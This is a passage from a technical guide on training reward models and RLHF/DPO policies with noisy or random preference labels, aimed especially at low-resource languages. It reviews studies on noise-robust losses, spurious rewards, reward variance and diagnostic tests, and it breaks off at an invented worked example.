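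The 78.9% came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model, which had already been trained on part of that dataset, kept 92.7%. Some of the robustness may therefore come from what a model learned before training on the noisy labels. If so, a model trained on little Santali may tolerate less label noise in that language.

Although the rankings often survived, the models became much less confident, and the probability they gave to the preferred answer moved towards 0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive what a reward model learns if it has enough data. If people truly prefer an answer with probability p, the reward model learns

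$$\sigma(\text{score gap}) = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

When fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better answer still gets the higher score. But even if everyone prefers that answer, the reward model's confidence in it can't exceed 1 − η, where η is the fraction of labels flipped. The largest possible score gap is 0.85 at 30% noise, 0.41 at 40% and 0.20 at 45%. Smaller gaps change the policy less during RLHF, unless the team also relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

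Low confidence can make a model look better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely match how often it is right. On one dataset, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. A model that always gives 50% would have no calibration error, so calibration error can't show whether the labels contain a signal.

Afsharrad and colleagues, whose model learned almost nothing from entirely random labels, also replaced only some of the labels. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters.

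A replaced label is correct by chance about half the time, so replacing three quarters of the labels is roughly like flipping 37.5% of them. At that rate, the 8,677 training examples were equivalent to about 540 clean ones, and the model still reached 72% accuracy in English. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers altered how strongly each label favoured an answer but not which answer it favoured.

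Experiments like these usually leave the test labels intact, but a team with noisy annotators probably has held-out labels as noisy as its training labels. If training noise lowers a reward model's true accuracy from 70% to 66.8%, its measured accuracy on a test set with 30% of the labels flipped will be only 56.7%. The reward model could be useful even though its measured accuracy is close to chance.

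### Losses that allow for noise

If a team knows the noise rate, it can correct the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO (rDPO), a correction from 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \eta\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\eta}$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded preference, and the second is the loss for the opposite preference. The effects of the wrong labels cancel when averaged over many pairs, so the result equals the loss on correct labels. But the correction magnifies chance variation. At 40% noise, it takes three times the loss for the recorded preference and subtracts twice the loss for the opposite one, so a small dataset can give very unstable results.

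Correcting for the overall noise rate may not improve rankings. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO estimated the strength of preferences better than ordinary DPO, but the direction of its learned weights was no more accurate. It was off by 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with patterned ones. Pairwise accuracy in such a model depends only on that direction, so correcting the loss would be unlikely to raise a reward model's accuracy above chance.

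The loss that Wang and colleagues propose limits the influence of any one pair. If Δ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With no noise, a is zero and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to a label approaches zero. With noise, the loss levels off, so fitting a label that contradicts everything else the model has learned reduces it only a little.

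Wang and colleagues tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers, which GPT-5 then compared with the starting model's usual answer. On summaries with 40% of labels flipped, the answers picked by a 3-billion-parameter reward model won 69.1% of comparisons when it was trained with the ordinary loss and 77.5% with the new loss. The improvement on dialogue was smaller, from 69.7% to 72.6%.

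They also argue that it is safe to set the assumed noise rate too high, which would help a team that can only guess the rate. Their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly preferred. If people are split 60 to 40, assuming too much noise would make the model treat a mild majority as a strong one.

### Finding the wrong labels

Other methods try to work out which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as it is, ½ removes its effect and 0 reverses it. The method lowers the weight when the label strongly contradicts the prediction of the model being trained. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each pair is to be correctly labelled, flipped or a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly.

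Luo and colleagues compared these methods on 19,852 English pairs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often each tuned model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, as judged by a separate reward model.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true noise rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
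| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did as well with 30% of labels flipped as with none, but it isn't clear that they did so by finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more than it corrected the others. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage may come from gentler training rather than from correcting labels.

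A single label also reveals little about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that, if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even an observer who knows the true score gap d between two answers will misjudge it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

The observer is wrong 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 45% of the time when it is 0.2. A real method has to estimate the gap from the same noisy data. Even after a second pass through the training data, only 24 to 50% of the pairs that RW-DPO flagged had been flipped, depending on the flip rate. In a language where the model still ranks answers at chance, its disagreements with the labels would be almost useless for identifying which labels are wrong.

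Giving less weight to pairs that look mislabelled can make training worse when the errors follow a pattern. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model assigns low probability and needs no estimate of the noise rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested it on English dialogue with flips that favoured shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, probably because the model learned early on to prefer short answers and then gave less weight to the correct labels that contradicted this rule. Cho and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens easily when the model changes slightly, declined more gradually.

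*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead uses features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. Luo and colleagues point out that this is reliable only if the features capture the real pattern of errors.

### Why nothing works at 50%

At a noise rate of 50%, the label is a coin toss whichever answer is better. Reversing every true preference would leave the labels just as likely as before, so no calculation can recover the preferences from them. Among the corrected losses, rDPO's has a denominator of zero at this rate, and the one from Wang and colleagues is zero whatever the scores.

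The argument holds only if every pair has 50% noise. If half the annotators were always right and the other half always wrong, the overall rate would also be 50%, but a team that knew who had labelled each pair could recover every correct label once it found out which half to trust.

You can't tell from the labels alone whether more than half of them are flipped, because 40% noise looks the same as 60% noise with all the true preferences reversed. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with feedback on single answers, makes the more general point that noise rates usually can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, and adds a small set of clean labels.

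Measuring heavy noise also takes far fewer pairs with a small clean set than by comparing annotators with each other. Two annotators who each mislabel 40% of pairs agree on only 52% of them, and distinguishing that from chance takes about 3,900 pairs with two labels each. Each annotator would match a trusted label 60% of the time, which the team could distinguish from chance with about 150 pairs. The trusted labels could come from experienced speakers who discuss each pair until they agree.

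### Noise in large and small datasets

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the benefit of preference data grows with the number of comparisons, M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons. Smaller models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The large model's scores for the chosen answers rose roughly in line with √(log M), so each doubling of the data added slightly less than the one before.

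The same curve fitted well when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. For the two smaller models, it explained about 95% of the variation in the results, compared with 99% without noise. The fit shows that extra data keeps helping in the same way, but it doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality. The noise was also a milder kind, since most errors were on pairs where the two responses were nearly tied.

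On such a flat curve, a large dataset can tolerate a lot of noise. Uniform noise of 33.6% would cut the effective data to about a tenth, so 300,000 pairs would still be worth about 32,000. A dataset of 3,000 pairs would be worth about 320, fewer than the smallest number of pairs in the experiment. Results from large English datasets therefore can't show that a few thousand noisy pairs are enough.

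### Three labels or three pairs?

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels and its annotators are right 60% of the time, a noise rate of 40%. It could label 3,000 pairs once each, or label 1,000 pairs three times each and keep the majority label.

If the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Voting thus reduces the noise rate from 40% to 35.2%. Multiplying the number of pairs by (1 − 2η)² gives their approximate worth in clean pairs:

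$$3{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 120, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.296^2 \approx 88$$

By this measure, labelling more pairs once is better at every noise rate below 50%, because taking the majority of three labels makes a pair at most 2.25 times as valuable but requires three times as many labels.

Keeping only the majority label also discards whether the vote was unanimous. In this example, a unanimous verdict is right 77% of the time and a two-to-one verdict only 60%. If the team weights each pair by the reliability of its verdict, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 111 clean ones, nearly as many as the 120 from single labels.

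Three labels per pair become the better choice when pairs are expensive to produce. With majority voting, this happens once producing a pair costs more than about 0.7 times as much as labelling it. If the team uses all three votes instead, the threshold is about 0.12. Machine-written answers are usually cheap enough to favour single labels, but answers written by hand in Bodo are not.

Improving label accuracy is worth more than either option. Raising annotators' accuracy from 60% to 70% makes each label four times as valuable, so the team could pay nearly four times as much per label and still get more for its money. Clearer instructions, or pairs of answers that differ more, might raise accuracy as much for less.

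These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which may not be true of large collections of existing labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved its reward model, while adding curated data did improve it. Its annotated pairs cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, so 3,000 would cost $300 to $2,100.

The team could also use its labels to train a small classifier to label more pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained one on a language model's internal activations with 500 labelled English pairs, then used it to label many more. DPO on the classifier's labels worked about as well as DPO on 1,000 to 2,500 of the original labels. The gain depends on how well the language model represents the text, and the classifier's mistakes are likely to follow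 a pattern. Native speakers should therefore check a sample of its labels before the team trains on them.

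## Random and inaccurate rewards: when training improves a model anyway

Experiments in mathematics show that a policy's improvement after RLHF on suspect labels doesn't prove that the labels were informative.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer against the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Even rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

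Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, usually gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains shrank on AIME 2025, whose competition problems were written after Qwen's training data ended. There, every substitute for the correct reward changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

### Where the gain comes from

The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did so on 65% of the problems and solved 60.9% of those, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of problems with code to as much as 95.6%. But Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without training, by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python." A better prompt could therefore have produced much of the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and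 Prabhu similarly criticize claims about reinforcement learning. They argue that a tuned model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples, which requires no training.

It is less obvious why a coin toss would favour code. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and converts their rewards into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

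where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s_r its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely. With random rewards, A averages zero for every kind of answer, so the changes should cancel out.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move a token's probability between rounds of sampling. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never does, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, the consistent gain disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

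Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute these gains to model strength, because an accurate model writes few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

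A third explanation is that the test was contaminated. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's original training data included common maths benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that when given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

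### Random rewards on OLMo-2

Random rewards can also help on problems that no model has seen, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic. Neither correct nor random rewards helped when the version came from early in the model's original training. When it came from the end of the main training phase, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones only 4.3. When it came from shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

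The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four finished, on average, close to where they had started. The effect also varied across the twelve versions from the later phase, where average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by luck, so the explanation from Chen, Li and colleagues can't account for the difference. Something about the starting model besides the quality of its answers must also matter.

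Another test replaced the text of every maths question with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Apparently, training can bring out an ability the model already has even when the prompt only names the task.

They also prove that the random rewards could not tell the model which answers were correct, although some of them may have reinforced useful behaviour by chance. If R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the problem and H is the history of training so far, then

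$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

so the reward carries no information about correctness. To see why, imagine two training runs with the same coin tosses but different answer keys. Neither run consults its key, so every update is identical. The proof requires that nobody uses the key to decide when to stop or which run to keep. A team that kept the best of the eight runs would report a gain of 64 points, but it would have used the correct answers to find that run.

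### Wrong labels compared with random ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge a different part of the original result. They rechecked Shao and colleagues' "incorrect" solutions and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong solutions scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and about the same as one rewarded only for the format of its answers.

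Rewarding wrong solutions still improved the Qwen model's accuracy on its first attempt. When it had several attempts at each problem, however, the share it solved fell by up to 6.1 points compared with before training. The wrong solutions were the model's own, so rewarding them probably made it more consistent in both its good and bad habits.

Zhu and Kang also report that "random annotations" left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. They assigned each problem a random whole number as its solution and rewarded only answers that matched it, so nearly all the rewards went to wrong answers. In the coin-toss experiment, a right answer was as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

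Human errors also reduced accuracy. In a set of 600 database questions, 62% had faulty reference answers, and models trained on the original set were 5 to 12 points less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains unresolved, and that seems right. Clipping, contamination and model strength may all contribute in different experiments. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family and including random rewards as a baseline.

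### What carries over to preference data

These experiments use mathematics and other tasks with answers that a program can check. Preference data have no such answers, and the people or AI judges who evaluate the policy have their own biases. We therefore can't use the size of the gains to predict what random preference labels would do in Swahili. In English summaries and dialogue, DPO on labels with 50% noise made the model worse.

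However, the proof also applies outside mathematics. In any language, a coin toss carries no information about which of two answers is better, but training on labels chosen that way can still change the policy. An improved policy is therefore evidence that the labels carried information only if the team knows what the same training would have done with labels that carried none.

In a low-resource language, learning to reply in the right language could raise scores much as using Python did for Qwen. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian model that sometimes answered Norwegian prompts in English after brief tuning on English conversations. Its fluency score was 87.5%. Within about 50 steps of reinforcement learning, it replied consistently in Norwegian and scored around 93%. An AI judge supplied the rewards, so they were not random.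 But a team that saw such a jump could easily credit its preference labels for an improvement that much weaker feedback might have produced.

A reward model trained on shuffled preference labels also differs from a coin-toss reward because it is a fixed function of the text, whereas a coin toss can give the same answer a different reward each time. If the reward model happens to score long answers higher, as Wu's corrupted models tended to, the policy can learn to write longer ones. Evaluators who like long answers will then see an improvement.

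### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that high pairwise accuracy in a reward model does not guarantee a good policy, because the spread of its scores also matters. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt.

Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the direction in which RLHF changes the policy is

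$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Each answer y changes the policy in proportion to the gap between its score and the average score r̄. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat and the policy hardly changes.

Take a policy that writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. The slope of the expected score, with respect to the log-odds of the good answer, is

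$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

with p equal to one half. Scores of 1 and 0 give a slope of 0.25, and scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second starts out teaching 50 times more slowly.

A flat objective might not matter if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't do so quickly, because the slope's rate of change is also small when the variance is low. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as

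$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the two-answer example, but rescaling doesn't always help. A reward model's overall scale can look normal because its scores vary widely over answers the policy almost never writes, even though they barely differ among the answers the policy does write. Conversely, a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still improve the policy quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

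The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the truth. The researchers trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale. The table shows four of the rewards.

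| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models did better than the true scores. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial model. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94, but six points can't establish a general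 rule.

Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes until true quality levels off or declines. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but true quality did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of several finished answers, since only the ranking matters.

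The best reward model also depends on the policy. This matters for low-resource languages, where the gap between the scores of good and bad answers tends to shrink. A Basque policy may still learn slowly from a reward model that ranks Basque answers fairly well. GRPO scales small gaps back up by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in them.

### The accuracy paradox

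Before this theory appeared, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. The researchers trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long English answers, saved them at different stages of training, and used them to tune three small T5 language models. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness.

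Low variance could explain part of this. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model. But for factuality, its scores were less variable than the most accurate model's, so variance can't be the only cause.

The experiments were limited to one dataset, one type of reward model, and small, old language models. The policies were scored by other reward models with accuracies of about 70 to 78%, hardly better than the best reward models being tested, so a difference between two good policies could come from scoring errors. The result is a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't support using one with 50% accuracy.

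A reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset can also overstate how well it judges the policy's answers. In the table above, the model trained only on UltraFeedback scored 76.2% on answers from that dataset and 58.7% on the policy's own answers. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that improving a reward model beyond a certain point did not further improve RLHF results. When they compared answers from two policies, their best reward model disagreed with human annotators on 35 to 40% of pairs. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people, but removing the prompts that caused the mismatches improved the tuned policy.

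A team should therefore check accuracy and variance on answers that its own policy generates. A few hundred pairs of these answers, labelled by native speakers, would be a better guide to how much RLHF is likely to help than a much larger set of translated answers.

### What RLHF has to beat

Even if preference labels improve a policy, collecting them may not be the best use of a small budget. The simplest alternative is supervised tuning on translated examples. Another is to use English preferences, which trained better reward models than translated ones in experiments by Hong and colleagues. *CroCo* used English preferences, and Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGA* that CroCo's gains depended on ranking answers the model had written itself.

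Samuel and colleagues compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning in Norwegian, using no Norwegian preference labels. They started from a model trained on plenty of Norwegian text and tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each translated prompt, and an AI judge graded them using an English reference answer. The supervised model started from the same point but was trained directly on translated answers. Five native speakers compared the fluency of 300 pairs of answers.

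They preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the supervised model in 67.5% of comparisons, and to Mistral Nemo, the judge, in 91.8%. They also preferred the supervised model to Mistral Nemo in 87.5%. Norwegian pretraining therefore probably contributed more to fluency than the choice of tuning method.

The researchers repeated the training with eight judges, whose fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%. The resulting policies all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and their scores barely correlated with the judges' (0.067). The researchers suggest that the policies stayed fluent because each learned only from its own writing. If so, the policies' fluency isn't evidence that the judges recognised good Norwegian, and random rewards might have preserved that fluency too. The researchers did not ask the native speakers about helpfulness, where a better judge should make a difference.

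Supervised tuning also depends on the translator's quality. Models tuned on translations from the best system scored 85.7% for fluency, compared with 68.2% for models tuned on translations from the worst. Avoiding translated answers may matter even more in a language with only a poor translator.

*SAGA* replaces human labels with a parser, a program that analyses sentence grammar. The model writes 8 or 16 continuations of a short text, and the method scores each one for valid grammar and varied vocabulary. It pairs the best continuation with a clearly worse one, discards pairs with similar scores and trains the model with DPO. The next table shows native speakers' preferences in this study and the Norwegian one, with ties counted as half a win.

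| Comparison | Language | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning over translated supervised tuning | Norwegian | 67.5% |
| SAGA over the original model | Icelandic | 74% |
| SAGA over the original model | Danish | 62% |
| SAGA over the original model | Norwegian | 52% |

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues exclude ties, which gives SAGA figures of 80%, 69% and 52%. The Norwegian result is indistinguishable from chance, possibly because the original model already wrote almost flawless Norwegian. Agreement among the Danish annotators was low (Krippendorff's α = 0.12), but as a group they clearly preferred SAGA.

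The Icelandic comparison shows why a team needs a measure that it doesn't use in training. One online method raised the share of text that the training parser accepted from 70.4% to 82.7%, but lowered the share that an independent parser accepted from 75.8% to 71.8%. SAGA raised both shares, to 88.7% and 80.3%, but Icelandic speakers rated its text as more fluent and hardly more grammatical.

SAGA tests short continuations rather than answers to users' questions, so it can't replace preferences about helpfulness. But if a team's main complaint is bad grammar and a good parser exists, human preference labels have to do better than SAGA, which needs none.

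### A control run with shuffled labels

Comparing the tuned policy with the original model can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training. For that, the team needs to train a second policy with the same prompts, answers, starting model and training settings, but with shuffled labels, as in the control for a reward model. Native speakers then judge the answers without knowing which policy wrote each one.

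The team can train directly on the shuffled pairs if it uses DPO, but RLHF requires training a new reward model on them first. If that reward model learns no signal, it gives most answers similar scores, so the control policy may barely change. The policy trained on the real labels could then do better than the control merely because its reward model's scores varied more, even if that reward model had only learned to prefer longer answers. The team should rescale both reward models' scores to the same variance on the policy's answers, and compare policies that have moved about equally far from the starting model.

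The random-reward runs on OLMo-2 varied widely, so one run with real labels and one with shuffled labels aren't enough. A test at the 5% level needs at least three of each. If the labels made no difference, all three real-label runs would rank above all three shuffled runs one time in twenty. The team should fix the stopping point in advance, because picking the best checkpoint uses information from the evaluation.

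Speakers can compare each of the six policies with the original model on 50 prompts, for 300 comparisons in total. That many took each of the Norwegian annotators 15 to 20 hours. With 50 comparisons per policy, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test will detect only a large effect.

The comparison with the original model matters because training on shuffled labels can do harm. If a policy trained on real labels does better than the shuffled one but worse than the original, it has learned something from its labels, but the team would be better off without the training. If both policies improve on the original by the same amount, the gain probably came from something other than the labels, such as more consistent replies in the right language. The team could then try for the same gain with a better prompt or a short round of supervised tuning.

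It also helps to do a run with every label reversed. If the labels carry information that speakers care about, reversing them should produce a worse policy than shuffling them. If the real, shuffled and reversed labels all give similar results, the policy isn't learning from the labels. The labels may still contain a signal, since a policy can fail to learn it when the reward has low variance, so the team should check held-out accuracy before discarding them.

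## Telling the causes apart: a sequence of tests

Several causes can leave a reward model scoring near 50% on held-out pairs, so that score alone gives a team little idea of what to fix. Other tests can tell the causes apart. The table shows the results to expect when one cause is severe and nothing else is wrong. The "English version" column gives results for the same reward model trained and tested on the same pairs in English. These are the original pairs if the data was translated from English, or translations if native speakers labelled text written in their own language. The "stronger model" is an AI judge that reads the pairs in the target language and needs no training on them.

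| Cause | Agreement between native speakers | English version | Positive control | Stronger model | More pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent labelling mistakes | Low | Low | Pass | Low | Slow improvement |
| Opposite tastes | Low, but each person is consistent | Low | Pass | Low | No improvement |
| Answers too alike | Low | Low | Pass | Low | Slow improvement |
| Translation loss | High, but speakers often reject the labels | High | Pass | Low | Slow improvement |
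| Model incapacity | High | High | Fail | High | Little improvement |
| Too few pairs | High | Low | Pass | High | Clear improvement |

Mistakes, opposite tastes and answers that are too alike give nearly identical rows. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no amount of ordinary labelling can separate them. Suppose people split evenly on a pair of answers. They may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or they may all see no difference and pick one because they have to. If each person labels the pair once and must choose, the labels look the same in all three cases.

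Two changes to the labelling make the difference visible. A "no difference" option shows how often people have no preference, and repeated pairs show how much of the disagreement is stable:

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The first term is how often two people disagree, and the second is how often one person contradicts their earlier choice. τ measures how much people's stable preferences differ, from 0 if everyone leans the same way to 1 if half always choose one answer and half always choose the other. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first choice, since remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are.

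Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and they estimate τ separately for each pair. At the effect sizes they simulated, their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated choices for a single pair. Averaging over a few hundred pairs is more practical, and it is enough for a team to identify which problem dominates.

Translation loss can also look like answers that are too alike, because native speakers will see no difference between two answers if the translator has erased it. English speakers can settle this by judging the originals. Model incapacity and too few pairs are also easy to confuse, because in both cases native speakers agree and a stronger judge succeeds. Training on the English version separates them because it changes only the language, not the labels or the number of pairs.

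Small differences between languages are weak evidence of translation loss. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that switching only the language changed 10.7 to 14.4% of AI judges' verdicts. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87.8% in English to 83.7% in Chinese. A drop of four points could therefore come from inconsistency in the judge.

### The tests in order

The following sequence combines tests from separate studies. None of those studies validated the whole sequence, and nobody knows how often it would lead a team to the wrong cause.

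1. Check the test set for swapped columns, mishandled ties and invalid verdicts, and measure how well "pick the longer answer" does.
2. Ask one native speaker to read twenty pairs and say whether they make sense.
3. Run the positive control on the language model underneath the reward model.
4. Have a strong AI judge choose between the answers in the held-out pairs, in both orders, first in the target language and then in English translation.
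5. Train the reward model on the English version, and again on shuffled labels.
6. Have two native speakers label about 500 pairs without seeing the original labels. Include a "no difference" option and some repeated pairs.
7. Collect new pairs, with answers that differ more if the speakers often saw no difference.

The steps are mostly ordered from least to most time and money. The first three take a few hours. At the average price per call that Mikhailov and colleagues paid, having a model judge 500 pairs in both orders and both languages would cost about $3, though the strongest models cost more. At their price of $5 per human comparison, 1,000 judgments by native speakers would cost $5,000.

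The easiest tests to run can also end the search early. If even one predictor reliably beats chance, the text carries information about the labels, and the team can then use the human session to estimate the accuracy ceiling. A general AI judge is better for step 4 than another reward model, because Gureja and colleagues found that judges lost much less accuracy outside English.

Success on the English translations is good evidence that the original text carries a signal, because a translator that never sees the labels can't add information about them. Failure is harder to interpret, because translation can lose information. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a judge of toxic content did better on English translations than on the original text in six of seven low-resource languages. But in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), judging translations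 from Zulu shifted the scores and made them more extreme, possibly because of such a loss.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, translating Romanian claims into English partly restored the Llama model's accuracy, raising it from 17.9% to 50.5%, compared with 80% on the English originals. That pattern would fit a model that reads Romanian poorly and a translator that loses some of the meaning. The exact split between these two causes is unreliable, however, because the scores depend heavily on how readily the model answers "refuted".

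Testing four judges on two versions of the text makes eight tests. If each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is up to one in three, so the team should confirm any success on pairs it has not used before.

Asking the native speakers to give a reason for each choice takes little extra effort. In the Swahili maths study, Lundin and colleagues found that raters who preferred Fikiria most often cited its better Swahili (12 of 22 cases), while those who preferred GPT-4o mainly cited clearer explanations or better reasoning. Two people who weigh language and reasoning differently will disagree about which answer is better, even if they would agree on each quality separately.

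### A worked example

In an invented example, native speakers of a language called Orvic have compared 3,500 pairs of answers in that language, with one label per pair. A team trains a reward model on 3,000 pairs and tests it on the other 500. The model gets 260 right, or 52%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from 47.6% to 56.4%.

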